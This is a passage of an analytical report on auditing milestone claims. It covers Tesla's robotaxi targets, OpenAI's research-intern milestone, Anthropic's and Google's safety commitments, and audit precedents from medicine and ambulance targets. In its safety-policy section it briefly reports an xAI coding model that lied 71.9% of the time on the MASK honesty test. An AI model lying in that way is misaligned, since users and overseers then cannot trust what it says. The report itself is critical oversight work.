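| Residents, any service (end of 2025) | 170 million | 10 million | 0.06 | 39 million | 0.23 |
| Residents, no monitor (end of 2025) | 170 million | 0 | 0 | 31 million | 0.18 |
| Metro areas, any service (end of 2025) | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.88 |
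| Metro areas, no monitor (end of 2025) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 |

By autumn 2026, Tesla had delivered three-quarters of the driverless service in its October plan but less than a fifth of the one in its July plan, even on assumptions favorable to Tesla. The difference comes entirely from the change of target. The country's ten largest metro areas hold only about a quarter of its population, so covering all ten would have met only half of the July promise, and Tesla was not choosing the ten largest.

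Musk announced the new target prominently enough, on the same kind of call as the old one, but he didn't say how much smaller it was. Some listeners worked it out, including the brokerage platform Longport, which described the October plan as narrowed.

The zeros for driverless service at the end of 2025 are slightly harsh, because Elluswamy says Tesla began running fully unsupervised cars in Austin at about that time. Those cars had not yet carried paying passengers. A month later, the ratio for metro areas would have been 0.13 (one of eight), based on only a few cars.

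### "Zero notable incidents"

On the July call, Elluswamy said twice that Tesla had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", a phrase repeated in the headline *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). If we take the claim at face value, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/380,000 notable incidents per mile, or about one every 127,000 miles.

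That is a weak result. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) puts the human average at about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A fleet that crashed three times as often would still have about a 10% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than the human average, Tesla would have needed 1.5 million miles without a police-reported crash. It passed that distance sometime between early September and late October.

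The word "notable" is the bigger problem, because the rule only works if someone defines the event before counting. Elluswamy explained that any reports had been of other road users hitting Tesla's stationary cars. So there were reports, and Tesla decided they did not count. Tesla may well be right, since a stationary car is rarely to blame, but outsiders could not check because Tesla had redacted every crash narrative in the federal database as confidential business information, at least up to February 2026, when EVXL examined the database. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro all published their narratives. Tesla had also updated its report of a July 2025 crash five months later to add that someone had gone to the hospital with minor injuries.

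EVXL counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, most of them with a monitor aboard. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The count includes minor contacts that nobody would report to the police, so EVXL's comparison with human drivers is unfair to Tesla.

A more useful comparison is between Tesla's unsupervised and supervised cars. At one crash every 57,000 miles, a fleet would average between six and seven crashes in 380,000 miles, and the chance of having none is about one in 800. Either the unsupervised cars were much better than the supervised ones, or they drove easier routes, or "notable" leaves out most of the crashes included in the federal reports. Elluswamy's explanation suggests that the meaning of "notable" is at least part of the reason. The Next Web describes a passenger's video from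 September of a Tesla robotaxi driving through a line of plastic bollards, and nobody could tell from the July call whether that would count as notable.

### What the pay award counts

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. Its targets include a million robotaxis in operation and ten million active subscriptions to FSD, the software Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020, but he now has ten years to reach that number.

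In its 2025 proxy statement, Tesla asked shareholders to approve the award and defined FSD, under whatever name it is sold, as a system capable of "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". Read literally, "similar" could include driver assistance, and "specified" could mean any set of conditions, however narrow. The current product already qualifies. Tesla reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in its Q2 2026 filing, counted according to the award, but warns in a footnote elsewhere in the filing that the product requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Musk could therefore reach the FSD target even if Tesla never lets owners look away from the road. California's motor vehicle regulator had already brought a case over how Tesla marketed such features.

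"Subscription" is defined just as loosely. The award counts people who paid for the software once as well as those who pay monthly, so someone who bought the option in 2016 and whose car still can't drive itself could be one of the ten million. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July that 55% of the paying customers were one-time buyers.

The robotaxi target is stricter. Tesla's delivery count, which also follows the award, includes "any unsupervised Robotaxis placed into commercial operation", so a Bay Area car with a driver should not qualify. But a car might qualify if an employee follows it or a remote worker watches it continuously. The phrase also sets no minimum for rides, hours or area. A million cars that each gave one ride a week in a few suburbs could arguably meet the target, though Tesla would have little reason to build them.

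These definitions don't prove that anyone planned to narrow anything. Lawyers who write pay contracts prefer broad terms because technology and brand names change over ten years. The award also has other conditions, including very large increases in Tesla's market value. For an auditor, the definitions are useful mainly as a literal minimum that Tesla itself has written down. If Tesla announces that it has reached ten million FSD subscriptions, that number will measure how well the software sells, not whether it can drive alone.

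### Tesla's defense

Musk attributes the slow rollout to caution. He said in July 2026 that Tesla was scaling as fast as it could without harming anyone, and that "if we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news" and regulators would clamp down. This is plausible, and the Uber crash in 2018 and the end of Cruise's service both support it. Tesla's conduct also fits the explanation. Musk had promised a launch without monitors in the cars, but Tesla kept them in its Austin cars for seven months after the June launch, which a company that cared only about keeping its word would not have done.

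Caution is a good reason for a narrow launch, but it doesn't explain the July 2025 promise. Musk made it a month after he put monitors in a fleet of about ten cars, so he already knew how careful the company was being. Before the launch, he had also argued that Tesla's technology was "a general solution that works anywhere", unlike Waymo's, which spreads one city at a time. If the need for city-by-city care surprised him, Tesla has learned something important about its system and could explain what it learned.

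The second defense is regulation. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said on the July 2026 call that "regulatory situations are different city by city". All the promises for late 2025 depended on approvals, and the original record should keep those conditions. But the defense is weaker in Texas. State permits cannot explain the monitors in Austin in 2025, because Tesla was giving rides without monitors in Texas four months before the state began to require authorizations.

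In California the rules do require a driver in Tesla's cars, because the company operates there under a permit for ordinary chartered rides. Lambert, a critic of the company, attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to give the state the data that a more autonomous service would have to report. An auditor doesn't need to judge Tesla's motives, because a company can fairly point to the regulator only if it has applied for permission to run a more autonomous service and is waiting for a decision.

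Tesla's best argument is that the service later expanded. The fleet grew about a hundredfold in 18 months, Tesla removed the monitors in Austin, and unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 to about eight million in under five months. The June 2025 launch easily passes the last of the six checks, whether expansion followed. People who dismissed it as a stunt for influencers were wrong about what it would lead to.

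Expansion to new cities was slower. Elluswamy said in July that the time needed to launch in a new city would trend toward zero, until Tesla opened whole states at once. In late October, Tesla still offered unsupervised service in only the same six cities as in July. It spent those months adding cars and miles where it already operated, which was probably sensible but not what he had predicted.

### Owners' cars, ten years on

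On the October 2026 call, a shareholder asked when unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars, and Elluswamy answered "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Elluswamy described owners adding their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Lambert concludes that an owner's car would drive itself only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) gives the same quarter for the first customers' Model Ys to join.

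Tesla mentioned a company-run network on its website in 2016 and said that owners could earn money from a self-driving car only through that network, so the fleet is part of the original promise. The larger part was a private car that would take its owner anywhere without supervision. If Lambert has understood the plan correctly, an owner in Denver would gain nothing from it in 2027. Elluswamy may have been describing a first step, with private use to follow, but Tesla would then still need to set a date for private use.

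The user base has shrunk as well. Another question, which shareholders ranked fifth, was when owners of cars with Hardware 3 would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it and read out lower-ranked ones. Those owners now receive a reduced version of the software that still needs supervision. To its credit, Tesla has been open about the technical limit, but people who paid for the full product years ago still don't know what they will get.

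Tesla may also meet another milestone in name only. It says that customers could receive their first Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would not yet be able to use them. A forecast question about whether Tesla will "deliver" a Cybercab in 2026 could therefore resolve yes even if the customer cannot use the car.

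### The verdicts

Most of the promises fit one of the five outcomes, but some need two entries because Tesla changed the target before the deadline or met one part of the promise before another.

| Promise | Outcome by early December 2026 | Did Tesla disclose the reduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Coast-to-coast drive by end of 2017 | Missed | Nothing smaller replaced it |
| Self-driving for owners' cars (2016) | Undelivered after ten years; a narrower version due in 2027 | Partly: it described the plan but not what owners of older cars will get |
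| A million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed | Nothing smaller replaced it |
| Empty paid taxis in Austin in June 2025 | Narrowed at launch; first empty cars seven months late | Area and fleet openly, monitors quietly |
| Half the US population by end of 2025 | Replaced by a smaller target in October 2025, and missed | The new target openly, the size of the cut not at all |
| 8 to 10 metro areas by end of 2025 | Late: two at the deadline, seven by July 2026 | Yes: its filings list the status of each area |
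| No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by end of 2025 | Late: a few cars in January, apparently all by September | The mix of cars openly, the cars following behind less so |
| Double-digit weekly growth through 2026 | On course | Not applicable |

Quiet narrowing is rare in this record. The clearest case is the monitor in June 2025, and even that was public knowledge within days. More often, Tesla openly missed a target and Musk announced another, which shifted attention to the new date before anyone had judged whether the old target was met. The October 2025 plan is the best example, because it replaced a promise that was not due for more than two months. A scorer who waits for a company to claim success will never record such a failure, and needs to return to the original entry on its due date.

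## Milestones at AI laboratories

Tesla seldom revisited a target when it came due. OpenAI did so on 6 September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. Outsiders can't watch the system work inside a research laboratory, and general AI systems have no equivalent of J3016 or an ODD. An auditor can still ask what the system does, who can use it and how much help it needs.

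### What replaces the map

For a general AI system, the domain is the kinds of task it can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced the intern, sorts the company's use of AI with a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI. The taxonomy divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. An auditor could use these phases as a checklist, similar to the list of roads and weather in ISO's taxonomy.

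Task length also matters. Researchers usually measure it by the time a skilled person would need, so an AI system may take ten minutes or all night to finish a "four-hour task."

| Part | For a taxi | For an AI research system | What OpenAI reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Streets, hours and weather | Kinds and lengths of task | Growth in every category, but very little high-level planning |
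| User base | Who can book a ride | Who has access, and at what cost | Its own research staff, with the median researcher using agents daily |
| Autonomy | Monitors and remote staff | How often a person has to step in | Help with over half of the successful 4-8 hour tasks |

Access can shrink after launch, as Waymo's freeway service did. On 7 August, a month before the announcement, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to research environments with higher security because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had a good reason and disclosed it, but an auditor who tested the strongest model in July and again in late August would have found it usable in fewer places the second time.

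The best single measure of autonomy is probably the human time spent per completed task. Suppose a researcher needs six hours to do a job by hand. With an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, she spends 15 minutes writing instructions, 15 minutes correcting the agent as it works and 30 minutes checking the result. Her time per completed task falls sixfold if every attempt succeeds, but only threefold if half of them fail, because she then spends two hours for each success. A count of interventions would leave out the instructions, the checking and the failures.

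### How the wording changed

OpenAI announced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025, according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a LessWrong forum post. The site that hosts the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), dates the video four weeks later. Such discrepancies are one reason for an auditor to save the original.

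| Date | Speaker | What the intern would do | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | Blank |
| Oct 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Serve as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" | Blank |
| Mar 2026 | Pachocki | Tasks that would take a person a few days | People delegate the tasks |
| Apr 2026 | Pachocki | Specific technical ideas | Works "mostly autonomously", for less time than a full researcher |
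| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Under human direction |

In October, Pachocki warned that the dates might be quite wrong, while Altman called the goal "plausible" and recalled that OpenAI had missed others miserably. The original record should therefore list the milestone as a goal with a date and include both men's caveats.

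Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* credits Altman with the first announcement and quotes only his version. Pachocki had given the date several minutes earlier, in more demanding wording that required the intern to speed up OpenAI's own research. A record based on Engadget's article would omit that requirement.

The March description comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* summarizes the interview and adds that the intern was "set to ship" in September. The record should still list OpenAI's researchers as the users, because Pachocki had described a tool for them, even though "set to ship" sounds like a product for customers.

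In April an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had reached the milestone. He answered, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work mostly autonomously and how specific its instructions must be. An intern might carry out a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect a system that year that could act on an instruction like "go solve alignment". The distinction is sensible, but he set no number of hours and no success rate. With five months left, he could still have set both before knowing the result.

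### What OpenAI measured

The most widely reported number in the September post was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, as of mid-August. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours its agents run and dividing by eight. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours each generates three agent-workdays, regardless of how many problems the agents solve.

The Rundown AI points out that the figure measures running time rather than useful research, and that OpenAI counts support staff as researchers. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, also recognizes that readers could easily misunderstand the figure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misstates it by writing that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day the humans work.

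Spending also doesn't show what the agents achieved, though it is good evidence that the staff find them worth using and that some use them far more than others. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 by November.

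The intervention rate is much more useful. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This rate leaves out failed tasks, so if agents attempt 100 tasks, succeed at 60 and need help with 32 of those, they have finished only 28 of the 100 alone.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but research often ends without a clear result, so the remaining tasks may be easier than typical ones.

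On 18 November, OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4-8 hours | 13% | 35% |

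This is rapid progress, and a better measure of autonomy than anything in the September post. But success varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so the average depends on the mix of tasks. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring and one-fifth were writing this code, the average would be 68%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 36%.

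A laboratory could therefore nearly double its success rate just by giving its agents different work. OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January, so some of the improvement since March may come from a change in the mix of tasks. The auditor should ask for the October success rates weighted by the March task mix.

### Can it work for a few days?

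OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but these reports give success rates only for tasks that would take up to eight hours. Extrapolating from eight hours to three working days is risky.

If a 24-hour task were a chain of four six-hour tasks, each with an independent 35% chance of success without help, an agent would finish the whole chain only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). That estimate is probably too low. Applying the same calculation to the 46% success rate on three-hour tasks gives 21% for six-hour tasks, but the actual rate was 35%.

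Alternatively, suppose that each doubling in length reduces the success rate by the same proportion as the step from three hours to six. The rate would then fall to about 27% at 12 hours and 20% at 24. These two simple assumptions give answers that differ by a factor of 13, and OpenAI's published data can't show which is closer to the truth. Tasks that people hand over in one piece may also differ from those they break up.

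These rates are for unaided work, which OpenAI's definition doesn't require. The system may well complete many tasks of this length with a person directing it. The company would need to publish how many it completes and with how much help.

### A fair description, or a definition supplied with the verdict?

OpenAI can fairly argue that "intern" was accurate, since interns get well-defined tasks and need direction. Pachocki had described the length of the tasks and the need for specific instructions months before the deadline, so the company did not invent those limits in September. One detail became stricter, since a skilled researcher does more work in a few days than just anyone would.

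The Information reported before the deadline that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is an employee's opinion, but it is some evidence of how the model compares with people, since Brown has presumably supervised enough junior researchers to judge.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for choosing the target, defining it, and then measuring and judging its own performance. It concedes that real interns need managing, so it doesn't object to the word "intern".

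The more serious problem is that the definition has no threshold. A system that "can carry out" tasks might succeed nine times in ten or once in a hundred. "Under human direction" could mean one instruction at the start or a correction every 20 minutes. OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", but did not say what it measured or what value would have counted as failure. Pachocki's phrase "mostly autonomously" would have been harder to satisfy, and it is missing from the final definition.

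The original milestone also required the intern to meaningfully accelerate research. OpenAI reported that many of its staff had the impression that it did, and that each active experimenter was running more experiments than ever. It also acknowledged that its computing power had grown and that overall progress would probably lag behind such numbers. Gear Live would settle the question by checking whether better models arrive faster, but more computing power could also produce that result.

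People can badly misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In 2025 the evaluation group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by experienced open-source programmers. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when the tools were allowed. Those tools are long obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. The method would still work, and OpenAI could use it on its own staff.

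OpenAI met the literal minimum of its goal, and probably met the goal as Pachocki explained it. An ordinary listener in October 2025 might have pictured an assistant that takes an assignment, works on it for days and comes back with a result, and OpenAI has not shown that it has one. But the company put its definition next to its claim and reported the interventions in the same post, so this isn't quiet narrowing. A fair entry would be "met by the developer's definition, with reliability on multi-day tasks unknown".

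The goal for March 2028 needs a definition sooner. In October 2025 Pachocki described that system as a "fully automated AI researcher" that would deliver larger projects autonomously. In the September 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI may consider these the same system, or it may have decided that supervision is necessary for safety, which would be a good reason to narrow the goal. Either way, an auditor who records both wordings now won't have to reconstruct them in 2028.

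### Ninety percent of whose code?

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

This was a forecast rather than a promise, since Amodei has no control over most of the world's programmers. The deadline for the first part was 10 September 2025. He made the degree of autonomy fairly clear by explaining what people would still do. He didn't clearly specify the domain, and most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. But he had introduced the forecast as something "we are finding", so he may have been generalizing from what he saw at Anthropic.

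In October 2025, in a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, Amodei acknowledged that some people thought the prediction had failed, but said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. He was still claiming success, now for a few selected firms instead of an industry. He stated the new limits openly, though he didn't concede that the forecast had been broader.

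Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined the claim that month. He judged that the forecast was wrong in its straightforward sense, and that whether the narrower claim about Anthropic was true depended on what counted as code.

AI's measured share of a company's code can depend heavily on how the lines are counted. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines by hand for the company's main product, and an AI system writes 900. If 600 of the 900 are scripts that the engineer runs once and deletes, AI has written 90% of all the lines but only 75% of those that the company keeps. The company could honestly report either figure. Weighting lines by how hard they were to write would probably give AI a smaller share.

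Anthropic's later statements suggest that even the narrower claim may have been premature. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the code across the company. In October 2026 Anthropic made a securities filing as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae's report on the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. This figure deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing.

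Anthropic's figure dates from September 2026, a year after the deadline, and covers a single company whose engineers build the tool they use. It doesn't prove that the share was below 90% in September 2025, because Anthropic may have counted differently at different times. A scorer should mark the original forecast wrong and separately record the narrower claim about Anthropic as true by September 2026 at the latest.

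Pachocki said in April 2026 that OpenAI was using Codex, its coding agent, for the majority of its actual coding. Many critics in 2025 thought Amodei's forecast absurd, but at the leading laboratories it turned out to be premature. The forecast was bad on timing and scope but good on direction, so a single verdict would be incomplete.

### When is a release experimental?

Safety commitments are often tied to events rather than dates. A company might promise to publish a report when it releases a model, or to strengthen its security before a model passes some threshold. It can then change whether it has met the commitment by redefining the event.

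In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish reports, including safety evaluation results, on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. Companies usually put this information in a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model its most intelligent yet and within days offered it to free users of the Gemini app. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because the release was "experimental". She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when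 the model became generally available.

There are good reasons to separate trials from finished products. If developers had to complete a full report before every small test, they might run fewer tests or publish reports that were out of date within a week. Google's explanation would have been convincing if the company had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to 500 invited testers.

The label "experimental" described the company's plans for the model, but anyone with a free account could soon try it. The risks of a powerful model depend on who has access to it rather than on its label. Measured by user base, this was a public release, and the 2023 commitment referred to public releases without making an exception for experimental ones.

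Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and took more than a month to provide details of its safety testing. The card was early under the company's own rule, which allowed it to wait until general availability on 17 June, 12 weeks after the launch. It was three weeks late under the ordinary meaning of "public release", and the details were later still. In August, after 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking similar commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

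The delay was fairly short, and there is no sign that it hurt anyone. The rule is more worrying, because a company that decides when a model stops being experimental also decides when its report is due. An auditor can avoid this by defining the event by who has access, for example "the first day on which any adult in the United States can use the model without an invitation".

### Which thieves must the lock stop?

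Anthropic's case depended on which attackers its security standard covered. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

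On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections. Just over a week earlier, it had amended the security standard to no longer require protection against "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

Greenblatt criticized the change the day after the launch. He welcomed the new protections but objected to Anthropic loosening its standard at the last minute and then announcing that it had met it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because the excluded group might include a large share of the technical staff. Outsiders couldn't check, since Anthropic had not published how many employees had such access.

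Anthropic presented the amendment as a minor change to the standard's scope. The standard already excluded some of the most capable attackers, such as those with a state's resources, and on this view it should also exclude insiders with privileged access. This position is coherent, because people who need the weights to do their jobs are much harder to stop than outsiders, and few companies could promise to stop all of them.

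Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the old standard had been impossible to meet in time, Anthropic might have delayed the model, or it might have decided that the model didn't need ASL-3. That decision would have left the weights less secure than they were under the amended standard.

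The timing remains hard to defend. If Anthropic had decided a year earlier that ASL-3 should not cover these insiders, the change would have looked routine. Making it days before the launch suggests that the company adjusted the standard to fit the security it had, though outsiders can't prove this.

The result on the prominence check is mixed. Anthropic published the amended policy, including the exclusion, before the launch, so groups that track changes to laboratory policies could find it. Most people who read in May that the company had activated ASL-3 would not have compared two versions of a long document. One sentence in the launch announcement would have been enough to inform them: "We have activated ASL-3, after removing protection against employees with access to the systems that hold our models."

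Anthropic could also have left the standard unchanged, activated everything it had ready, and declared an exception for insiders with a date for closing the gap. The weights would have been just as secure. The public record would have shown the requirement as unmet instead of met, and the company would have had a reason to finish the work.

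## Auditing milestone claims over time

Outsiders could spot Anthropic's last-minute change to its security standard by comparing two versions of the policy. An auditor who starts work on the day of a deadline may find only the latest version, so auditors need a series of saved copies to catch such changes. Making a company respond to these changes usually also requires a professional standard or a law.

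### Comparing versions

An auditor should save the announcement, terms of service, help pages, service map and any safety policy on the day of the promise, then weekly, and daily in the two weeks around the deadline. The map should preferably be saved as boundary coordinates, because software can calculate changes in area more reliably from those than from a screenshot. The terms of service matter because a company may disclose there that an employee can be aboard a car it advertises as driverless.

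Comparison software highlights every changed word, and most changes don't matter. One site compares versions of the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation page about what sellers may call self-driving. Between versions, the department changed "closes at" to "ran from" and added the outcome of the consultation. It also keeps a dated list of updates at the bottom of the page, which companies rarely do.

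Commercial trackers work on a larger scale. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 9,467 provisions in the policies of 59 AI platforms. One recent alert, rated "medium", was for a new date on the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding tool. Another, rated "high", was for a change to xAI's own name in its terms of service.

Text comparison misses changes that a company makes without editing any document. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and recorded when they refused to answer. This allowed them to detect unannounced changes in company policy. Booking the same few taxi trips every month can detect unannounced changes in a taxi service in the same way.

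### A tracker for safety policies

The Midas Project, an advocacy group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of those policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes the group's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The simplest case to audit required only a saved copy of the company's framework and a test score. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but Gallagher describes the rule as having no such exception.

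Asking questions at the right time also mattered in a Google case. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing is consistent with this, but Google's explanation could also be true.

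Anthropic's changes show why a tracker has to look for new documents as well as new versions. In February 2026 the company released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer included its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Comparing the two versions would reveal that change. But Anthropic had also published a separate and, in Gallagher's view, much thinner document to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Someone who watched only the original policy would not have known that the legally binding promises were in the other document.

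Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the February change. He said the old rules had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting that they had them could have forced it to slow down. If he is right, a looser commitment might lead to more honest measurements, although the public loses the stronger promise. The Midas Project wants stricter rules, so its dates and quotations are better evidence than its judgment that a company "evaded" a commitment.

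### What happened when researchers checked 67 clinical trials

The closest tested version of this method comes from medicine. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, meaning what they will measure and when. Switching outcomes after seeing the data can make a treatment look better than it is. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing the same reporting guidelines.

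For each trial, the team looked for a protocol written before the trial began. If none was public, it used the last registry entry from before that date. One researcher compared the planned outcomes with the published ones, another checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. The guidelines allow researchers to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct and did not judge the reasons. Open descoping and quiet narrowing differ in the same way, by whether the change is declared.

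| What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that needed a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put online all seven letters they received.

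Some of the editors' reasons were weak. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, but the comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. It and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, yet the average paper reported more than five unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals* argued more convincingly that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a reason to change an outcome, but papers should still disclose the change.

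The team posted all its working online and invited corrections. It learned of two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, both where the published paper had described a planned outcome in different words. That is a very low error rate, although it includes only the mistakes somebody noticed.

The 87% figure is weak evidence of how often AI companies narrow their milestones. A trial has dozens of small outcomes that authors can neglect, while a milestone usually has a handful of parts. Clinical trials have public registries, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, and one had three conflicting sets of planned outcomes. AI milestones have no registry. The journals' responses are more relevant, because an auditor likewise can't count on the organization that published a claim to publish the correction, and should arrange another outlet beforehand.

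### Crowding just inside the line

A large set of results can reveal a problem that no single result would. In the early 2000s the English health service rated its local organizations, called trusts, from zero to three stars, and a bad rating could cost managers their jobs. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an apparently dramatic improvement. Some trusts had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but after the target began to count toward the stars, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

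If ambulance crews record their times honestly, a chart of response times should decline fairly smoothly past the peak, with slightly fewer calls at each longer time. An inspection found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some times to bring them under eight minutes. Their charts could show a spike at eight minutes followed by a gap, as if someone had moved the calls that took between eight and nine, even though no single record of seven minutes and 58 seconds would look suspicious.

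Trusts could also improve their figures without altering any recorded times. The share of emergencies they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to more than 50%, and critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a loophole that closely resembles a token launch. The first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a motorbike, so a quarter of the patients who needed to go to the hospital faced a hidden wait for a vehicle that could carry them.

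For AI launches, the equivalent chart would show how many days before or after its deadline each launch took place. Suppose 40 launches fall within a week of their deadlines, 30 of them before and 10 after. If each launch were equally likely to fall on either side, 30 or more would come early only about once in 900 tries.

Companies choose their launch dates, and deadlines make people work harder, so honest companies will also launch in the final week before a deadline. A better test than timing alone is whether launches in that week are unusually small. If their median scope ratio for domain is 0.05, against 0.4 for launches with a month to spare, companies are probably cutting scope to meet the deadline. An auditor can then check whether the small launches grew over the next year.

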